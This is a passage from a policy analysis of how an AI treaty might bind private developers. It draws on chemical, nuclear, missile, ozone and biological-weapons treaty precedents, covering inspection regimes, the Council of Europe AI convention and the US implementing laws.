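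The most important recent challenge to this principle arose under the 1998 chemical weapons act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not made it clear enough that the act covered such a local assault, which state law already dealt with. That allowed them to leave *Missouri v. Holland* in place. The other three concluded or assumed that the act covered Bond's conduct, but thought that the Constitution did not allow it to.

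These cases are a smaller obstacle for AI than they may seem. An AI law would probably survive even if a later court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*, because Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce without a treaty, and building models in huge data centres to sell around the world is commerce. *Bond* still gives Congress a good reason to specify which developers and activities the law covers rather than copy broad language from a treaty.

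Inspections are harder because the Constitution protects business premises as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot remove that protection. Under the 1998 act, the owner of a chemical plant may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government then has to ask a judge for a warrant.

An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, and the government can get one without suspecting the company of wrongdoing. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report under the act and that the OPCW selected the plant by the proper procedure. For a plant making thiodiglycol, the government must also show that the site has not had more than one routine inspection that year. Once the inspection is authorized by law, deliberately obstructing it is illegal.

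A challenge inspection takes place at short notice because another party suspects a violation at a particular site. If the owner refuses consent, Congress requires the government to get a criminal search warrant by showing a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the act. The evidence might come from a foreign intelligence service that withholds some of it to protect its sources, and the judge might find the rest insufficient. The convention's drafters anticipated this problem, and its verification annex lets a state take account of "any constitutional obligations" on searches when it gives inspectors access.

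An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty. If China suspected that an American company was hiding a training run, the US government might have to persuade an American judge to approve an inspection, with whatever evidence China was willing to share. Congress could probably authorise routine visits to declared data centres, much as it did for chemical plants. Surprise visits to undeclared data centres, which a suspicious government would care about most, would be easier to challenge in court.

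The 1998 act also lets the president refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The convention lets states protect secrets during a challenge inspection, but it gives them no general right to refuse one. A president who used this power could therefore break the treaty while obeying American law.

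Supporters of the convention objected to this provision from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), they believed that such refusals would undercut one of the convention's founding ideas, and that the convention would be less effective if other countries gave themselves the same power. They also disliked a rule against sending chemical samples abroad for analysis. Congress wanted both provisions in order to protect national security and commercial secrets.

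The temptation to refuse would be greater with AI, because one data centre may serve both the armed forces and ordinary customers. An AI treaty could explicitly ban refusals, but American courts follow a clear statute over an earlier treaty, so a later Congress could restore the president's power to refuse.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the treatment of private companies was among the most contentious issues. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its members wrote the treaty with the EU and several countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule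 of law. As a framework convention, it consists mostly of broad principles, and each party decides how to apply them.

The first public drafts covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The negotiators removed that language from the version they published in July 2023, according to Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts. They then argued over two options. Under "opt-out", which the EU preferred, the treaty's rules would apply to companies unless a state exempted them. Under "opt-in", which the United States wanted, the rules would cover only public bodies and companies working for them, unless a state chose to add the rest of the private sector.

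In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a note by the American law firm Akin.

The American position had a practical explanation. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on interviews with people involved, writes that Congress was still debating how to regulate AI. President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators did not want to promise other countries company rules they had no authority to impose at home.

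Companies said relatively little. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part, but business attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. According to Hoxtell, American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and European ones would have to follow the EU's AI Act in any case.

Article 3 contains the compromise. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

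Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in side. That is broadly right, although a state that does not opt in still has a binding duty to do something about private AI. The duty is weak because, according to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), it does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can be enough. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full.

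The exemptions are an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to limit frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train an extremely powerful model and keep it in the laboratory without the convention applying, and this is the stage at which MIRI wants governments to intervene.

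In late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories but was not in force, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, and the EU is not a member state. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

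The few declarations so far show how much freedom Article 3 allows. The EU will apply the convention's principles to companies through its AI Act, which already binds them. Norway will also apply the principles to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any.

### Is the legal objection right?

Treaties can cover private companies. The United States has accepted a treaty duty to control private chemical plants and has passed a law that regulates them in detail, including the warrant an inspector needs when an owner refuses entry. In the Council of Europe talks, the United States refused to accept a treaty that covered companies, but it did not argue that such a treaty was legally impossible.

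A stronger criticism is that a treaty adds nothing to a government's ability to control its companies until the government passes a law to implement it. The United States took 18 months to do this after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar delay would be far more serious in AI, where developers can release several generations of models in that time. Britain avoided the problem by passing its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, a month before it ratified. An AI treaty could take effect only once the main parties had passed their laws. Each government would then know that the others had the power to restrain their companies, though it could not be sure they would use it.

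## Did nuclear agreements ever reach private companies?

Nuclear agreements have reached some private companies. Governments have always owned the warheads, but private companies have run reactors and made nuclear fuel since the 1950s, and international inspectors have been checking such plants for decades. Under one arms limitation treaty, Soviet inspectors also spent years watching the gate of a company's factory in Utah.

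### From government monopoly to licensed industry

The first US law on nuclear technology, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, created "a virtual government monopoly", according to *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, including any that might be produced later, according to *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. Companies still did much of the work, but as contractors handling government property. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

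In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on technical data and made a private nuclear industry a national goal. Companies could now own reactors if they had a federal licence, but they had to lease the enriched uranium from the government until Congress let them own it in 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) called government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and said the government would keep the control it needed.

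This history gave nuclear regulators an advantage that AI regulators lack. The US government controlled all nuclear technology before it allowed companies to enter the industry on its terms, so every American company that owned a nuclear power station needed a licence to run it. AI companies developed without licences, so an AI treaty would require governments to impose controls on businesses that already have products and customers.

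### Industry and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the NPT, West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing civilian nuclear programmes. The treaty would open their plants to inspection but exempt those of the nuclear-weapon states. Negotiators of an AI treaty would recognise many of the three countries' complaints.

West German critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty feared that inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets, and that Moscow might hold back German industry by claiming that civilian projects were secret weapons work. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported these fears to the US Secretary of State in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). He did not think they were the main reason for the opposition, and put more weight on West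 Germany's resentment at ranking permanently below Britain and France and its suspicion of a deal between Washington and Moscow. Governments negotiating over AI might likewise talk about trade secrets when their main concern is their standing relative to other countries.

Japanese companies also worried about industrial espionage, according to a declassified history of the talks released by the U.S. State Department. A Japanese ambassador argued that inspectors needed only to follow the flow of nuclear material. An Italian official feared that France, which did not intend to sign, might also escape European inspections and so attract nuclear investment. The American official who heard this complaint doubted that investors would go to France for that reason. The Italian concern was an early version of the worry that AI companies will move to whichever country regulates them least.

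On 2 December 1967, President Johnson tried to answer the charge of unfairness by promising that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would accept them on all its own nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". The offer covered private as well as government plants and would open more than 80 American reactors to inspectors, according to *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister, welcomed Johnson's offer as "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

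American officials had told the Japanese that US industry would not object to such inspections. They had some basis for this, because the IAEA was already inspecting a few American reactors, including a private power station at Rowe, Massachusetts. The Soviet Union did not match the offer. When Romania proposed in 1968 that every party accept safeguards, the Americans replied that the Soviet Union would not agree to such a treaty.

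Japan was still asking for equal treatment in 1969, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012). After strong American resistance, it asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which had its own inspectors. West Germany ratified the NPT only in 1974, after Euratom and the IAEA had signed an agreement on how their inspections would fit together. *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM* (Tsuzaki, 2014) describes that agreement as an essential precondition. Japan ratified in 1976. The dispute over inspections helped to delay these two important members for years.

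Johnson's offer achieved less than he had suggested. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA, and the American and British ones in theory allow roughly the access he described. But the agency has inspected few of their plants. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, gives cost as the main reason, since there is little benefit in checking whether a country that already has nuclear weapons is diverting fuel to make them. A US laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering all nuclear material in the five states, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA was then using.

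The best evidence that private industry can operate under international inspection therefore comes from countries such as Japan and Germany. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, where the NPT does not require inspections.

### How inspectors check a private fuel plant

Negotiators wrote many of industry's demands into the IAEA's standard inspection agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states (INFCIRC/153). The agreement still governs how inspectors treat private companies such as Mitsubishi Nuclear Fuel, which makes power-station fuel in Tokai, Japan.

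Japan is the party to the agreement, not Mitsubishi. The company measures the uranium that enters and leaves its plant, and the Japanese government reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of each month. From time to time the company also takes a physical inventory, much as a shop counts its stock. Inspectors can then compare the records with what is actually there:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

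Suppose a plant starts with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 40 and ships 45. It should have 95 tonnes left. If it can find only 94.98, 20 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. Inspectors can take their own measurements, have samples analysed, and use seals and surveillance equipment, so they do not have to rely on the company's figures.

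The agreement limits what inspectors may do. On routine visits, they can enter only agreed "strategic points" in the plant. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, and government officials may accompany them. The government can reject individual inspectors, which partly addresses the West German fear of communist spies, although the IAEA's Board can take up repeated refusals. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. If a design is especially sensitive, inspectors can study it in the country without taking a copy.

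A formula limits how much the IAEA can inspect a plant each year. It is based on "effective kilograms", which for most enriched uranium are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant that handles 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment has 500,000 × 0.04², or 800 effective kilograms. The maximum for a plant like this is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram, which comes to 420. The maximum for a power reactor is 50. Within these limits, the IAEA must inspect no more than it needs to. It normally gives a week's notice before visiting a plant that handles only low-enriched uranium, but it can make some routine visits unannounced.

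If a company obstructed inspectors, the IAEA would raise this with the government, which controls the company's licence. According to Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate*, West Germany suspended the licences of Transnuklear, a private nuclear fuel transporter, during a scandal over plutonium and other waste hidden in drums. Licensing let the government stop the company, but it had not prevented the abuse.

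### Undeclared work and the Additional Protocol

The NPT nearly lost its mandatory safeguards. In December 1967, a senior State Department official named Farley proposed replacing them with a general statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that mandatory safeguards would cover only declared facilities and miss secret work. The US arms control agency replied that rivals such as Egypt and Israel needed the reassurance, and it won the argument.

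But Farley had identified a real weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party, had been running a large secret weapons programme with equipment bought partly from European companies. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear material throughout.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, is meant to close this gap by letting the IAEA give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, as well as check the declared ones. A country that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make certain parts for enrichment equipment, even if those factories never handle uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can look for traces of nuclear material. The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets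 a site hide unrelated secrets, including commercial ones, as long as inspectors can still do their job.

The protocol requires less disclosure of private research than of government research. A state must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even when no nuclear material is involved. For purely private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about the most sensitive work, such as enrichment. A similar clause in an AI treaty would place the weakest requirements on research by private companies, which do most of the important work in AI.

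The protocol is in force in more than 140 states, but joining is voluntary. The American version took effect in 2009 and lets the US government exclude activities of direct national security significance.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

Companies build missiles as well as AI, so an arms limitation treaty can affect them. The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The United States particularly wanted this arrangement, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

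The Soviet Union chose a plant at Magna, Utah, for round-the-clock inspection. A private contractor, the Hercules Corporation, had made rocket motors there for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987. No arms plant in either country had been inspected round the clock before, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history of the inspections.

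Hercules was still making other rocket motors at Magna and had secrets to protect. It worked with the US government to build a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres of the site, and staff received security training. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to leave by a single road. Soviet inspectors arrived in July 1988. They could patrol the fence and watch every vehicle leaving the site, but could inspect only those with cargo larger than a set size, based on the first stage of a Pershing II. They could not enter the factory, and American escorts accompanied them.

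Gate inspections worked because nobody can smuggle a large rocket motor out in a car. Inspectors could also check for chips at the gate of a data centre, but someone could send a trained AI model out over a network cable.

The American inspectors had a harder job in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The state factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. To tell the two missiles apart, the Americans installed an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage inside a railcar.

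The Soviet side had not yet agreed that the X-ray machine was ready for use, and in March 1990 it sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them. The US Secretary of State protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. The machine was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each government had inspectors at the other's plant, so each had a reason to settle the dispute.

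Hercules itself had no legal obligation to the Soviet Union under the treaty. *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a study of how the treaty worked in practice, notes that legal responsibility lay exclusively with the US and Soviet governments.

The inspections at Magna are strong evidence that a rival power's inspectors can work at a private American site. They are weaker evidence that a treaty can restrain private business, because Hercules made Pershing motors for the US government, which could end production by no longer buying them. OpenAI or Google would still have other customers if the government stopped buying AI.

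### The Khan network

The worst failure of nuclear controls involved private suppliers. In the early 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of who supplied the parts home to Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. There he became a leading figure in the country's nuclear weapons programme. He and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

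To fill Libya's order, for example, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, to make centrifuge parts under a contract worth about $3.4 million. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American and European authorities had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where they found Libya-bound parts from the Malaysian factory.

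Malaysia was a party to the NPT, but the factory handled no uranium, so the IAEA had no nuclear material to account for there. The treaty restricted exports of equipment specially designed for processing nuclear material. However, Malaysia had no comprehensive law for controlling such exports until 2010, and workers at an ordinary machine shop could make parts without knowing what they were for. Work on AI could spread similarly if developers rented computing power through companies that did not know or ask what it was for.

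Few of those involved received heavy punishment. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in prison in 2008. Three members of a Swiss family of engineers, who had also helped American intelligence, pleaded guilty in 2012 and served no further prison time.

### Resolution 1540

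The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004 in response to the Khan affair and to the fear of nuclear terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution binds every UN member, including those that have not signed the NPT. Each state must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also track and protect related materials and control their export.

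The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when carrying out activities the resolution covers. A company doing work that its government has licensed therefore falls outside the definition, although the rules on exports and security still affect it. The main targets are smugglers and terrorists. Even so, the resolution is the clearest evidence that international security law can deal with private conduct, because it requires almost 200 governments to regulate what people and businesses do.

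Compliance is harder to measure. A Security Council committee collects reports from governments, and more than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent at least one, though many missed the first deadline. The committee has found steady progress in passing laws but large gaps between countries, and has treated full implementation as a long-term task. It has no inspectors of its own. A report can show that an export law exists, but not whether customs agencies have the staff or training to enforce it.

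Some governments objected in 2004 that the UN Security Council's 15 members were making law for everyone else. The Council could take the same approach to AI, and its rules would cover countries that refused to sign a treaty. The United States and China would have to agree first, since each has a veto.

### How much of the objection survives?

Nuclear agreements reached companies mostly as licensed operators or government contractors. The limits on arsenals never depended on a company's willingness to obey them, because a company like Hercules could make a rocket motor but could not own a nuclear-armed missile.

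The NPT depends on companies but requires fairly little of them. Mitsubishi can sell as much reactor fuel as it likes if it can account for the uranium. An AI treaty like MIRI's would restrict companies much more, because it would stop them from building the more powerful systems they are competing to make.

In the closest nuclear parallel, an American president stopped a private industry on security grounds without a treaty requiring it. In the 1970s a private company, Allied-General Nuclear Services, built a large reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1977, after investors had paid for the plant, President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely because he feared that the spread of plutonium would help more countries make bombs. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the plant never opened commercially. Britain,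 France and Japan carried on reprocessing, which an agreement between governments would be meant to prevent.

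## How have other treaties controlled private industry?

Companies built the chemical and drug industries to serve ordinary customers, and treaties came later. That makes them more like AI than the nuclear industry is, since it began as a government monopoly. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends international inspectors into private plants, and the Montreal Protocol made companies stop producing a group of profitable chemicals. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating inspections of laboratories and drug factories, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

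### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, explains how they differ. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the ink solvent and mustard gas ingredient thiodiglycol, have some legitimate uses, but companies do not make them in large commercial quantities. Companies do make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

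Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals have no ceiling, but a company must report to its government above one threshold and may be inspected above a higher one. These thresholds are one and ten tonnes a year for thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, and 30 and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because a factory that makes pesticides might be able to switch to nerve agents.

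Governments send these figures to the OPCW every year. In Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero sends them, under a law that covers universities and individuals as well as companies. The UK government (2016) publishes a guide for companies that expect a visit, with separate advice for each type of site.

By the end of 2024, 80 countries had sites large enough to inspect, 5,072 in all, according to the OPCW (2025). Inspectors visited 200 of them that year:

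| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that rate, inspectors would need more than 30 years to visit every plant in the bottom row once. Under the convention, no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year of its Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, however many it has. These plants get five days' notice, and a visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Schedule 2 plants get two days' notice, and inspectors can stay for four days.

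The inspections rarely find anything alarming. In 2024 inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance. They raised issues for further attention at 11 sites, and after 108 inspections they asked for more information in the country's declarations. Three other visits were unnecessary because of errors in declarations. These results are consistent with companies obeying the rules, but a company making weapons would be very unlikely to declare the plant. Inspectors also took samples for analysis on only six visits.

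Trade records are less reliable. Countries declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 of them showed discrepancies. Tracking AI chips by comparing export and import records would likely run into similar problems, though officials can at least count chips individually.

The OPCW has also struggled to keep up its industrial inspections. It inspected 241 industrial sites a year before the Covid-19 pandemic but only 80 in 2021, and planned to return to 241 in 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). A budget shortfall may now prevent that. On 23 November, Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had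 not paid its full share. The agency's new head told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A major power can therefore weaken an inspectorate by withholding money, without leaving the treaty or breaking any rule about weapons.

### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies helped write the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, advised the negotiators, and several governments held trial inspections at working plants to see which procedures companies could accept. In 1989, industry representatives told a conference of governments in Canberra that they supported a ban on chemical weapons.

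The companies had little to lose, since hardly any of them sold chemical weapons, and they could greatly improve their reputations. Iraq had been using poison gas against Iran and Kurdish civilians, and investigators had traced some of the ingredients and equipment to Western suppliers. Companies that took part in the negotiations could also protect their trade secrets.

Many of those protections ended up in the convention. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements. Under the convention's rules on managed access, a site can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The government must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are unrelated to chemical weapons. A special commission handles disputes about leaks. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) calls the agency's confidentiality policy essential because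 its inspections are intrusive.

Companies also had a financial reason to want their country in the treaty, because parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26. By September 2025, only four countries were not parties: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified.

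China accepts these visits. The OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection there in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Chinese government is therefore used to international inspectors in its factories, at least for products as familiar as industrial chemicals.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which a party can request and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop. The OPCW trains for these inspections, but by October 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no government had requested one. Scher would include the same tool in an AI treaty, to look for secret data centres.

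Governments probably avoid requesting challenge inspections for several reasons. A government that accuses a rival and finds nothing embarrasses itself. It may also have to reveal how it got its information, and the rival may demand an inspection in return. Asking for an explanation through the OPCW is less confrontational. Supporters can argue that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating even if nobody carries it out, but there is no good way to test this.

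Syria gives reason to doubt how well the Chemical Weapons Convention works. It joined in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but the OPCW was never able to confirm that it had declared everything. The agency later identified Syrian armed forces as the perpetrators of several chemical attacks. Other governments responded with special investigations but never asked for a challenge inspection. Since the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors have found evidence of at least two more locations that Syria should have declared. The worst known cheating under the convention was therefore by a government, not a private company.

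The schedules can also go out of date. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The convention's general ban already covered it, but nobody had to declare it until June 2020, when its addition to Schedule 1 took effect. A two-year delay would matter more in AI, where a threshold can become outdated in months.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that researchers consider the convention's control of ingredients a strong analogy for controlling chips. The analogy is weaker after training, because finished models are easy to copy. Like the NPT, the convention requires much less of companies than MIRI's draft would, since a chemical company can still sell nearly everything it sold before.

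### The Montreal Protocol and a profitable product

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had to give up a product. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled the contents of spray cans and formed the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

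Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in industrialised countries and 2010 in developing ones, with a few exemptions for products such as asthma inhalers. The treaty limits each country's production and also its consumption, which it calculates as follows:

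Consumption = production + imports − exports

A country therefore cannot meet its target by closing its own factories and buying CFCs from abroad.

Governments applied the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs to companies through licences and quotas. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave each American producer an allowance based on its output in 1986, and reduced the allowances as the national limit fell. Companies could buy and sell allowances, but making CFCs without one was illegal. Congress also taxed CFCs from 1990, which made substitutes more competitive. A government could similarly divide a national limit on compute among AI developers, although allowances based on past use would favour the companies that are already ahead.

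The Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries that didn't join. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-members a year after it took effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer trading partners. Developing countries that joined also got an extra ten years to comply and help with the cost from a fund that has since received more than $4 billion. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Today every UN member is a party.

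Industry fought regulation of CFCs at first. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly questioned the science in the 1970s. It looked for substitutes but cut back that research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked expensive. In 1986 the American industry's lobbying group changed its position and supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans, and companies feared that Congress would impose further rules that their European competitors would not face.

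DuPont resisted a full phase-out for a little longer. In early March 1988, its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Before the end of the month, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

In 1986, the year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont knew which chemicals might replace CFCs but thought it would need about five years to bring them to market. Few customers would pay more for substitutes while CFCs were cheap and legal. The treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes, and DuPont could expect to sell them. AI developers have no obvious replacement product. They could sell existing models or more specialised systems, but a customer who wants the most capable AI available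 would not see these as equivalent.

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. According to a 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors. Governments report their own figures, and scientists can check whether the totals are believable by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists found that the reported totals for one gas were not believable.

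CFC-11 is a gas that was used mainly to make foam, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but emissions should have been falling. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues found that global emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, and the measurements pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify a country.

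The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China. People at 18 companies said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues, provided stronger evidence. The team used frequent measurements from stations on the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan. Concentrations of CFC-11 rose sharply when air arrived from certain directions. The team then used weather models to work out where the gas came from and how much was being emitted.

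Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes (one standard deviation), mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. The source of the rest remained unknown, partly because many regions have no monitoring station close enough to detect such emissions.

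Chinese officials doubted that illegal production was large enough to explain the figures, but they inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to ten months in prison for using CFC-11.

Emissions had already fallen by then. In a later study, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 (± 6,000) tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 (± 3,000) tonnes below their 2014–2017 average, which returned them to roughly their level before the rise.

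This episode gives reason to hope that a government will act against its own companies. China responded within about a year after foreign scientists produced evidence that was hard to dismiss. However, the illegal production had gone on for several years before anyone noticed, and the scientists were lucky to have two stations downwind.

They also had a gas to track that has almost no natural sources and stays in the air for about 50 years. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat whether the work inside is permitted or banned.

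### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or holding biological weapons, but it did not set up a body to inspect them. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the deaths. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

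In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit suspicious sites, including private ones. In 1994 Russian officials visited facilities belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. One was a factory in Indiana that the US government had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons and Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The visits did not settle anyone's suspicions, and the arrangement soon broke down. American drug companies became wary of inspections as a result.

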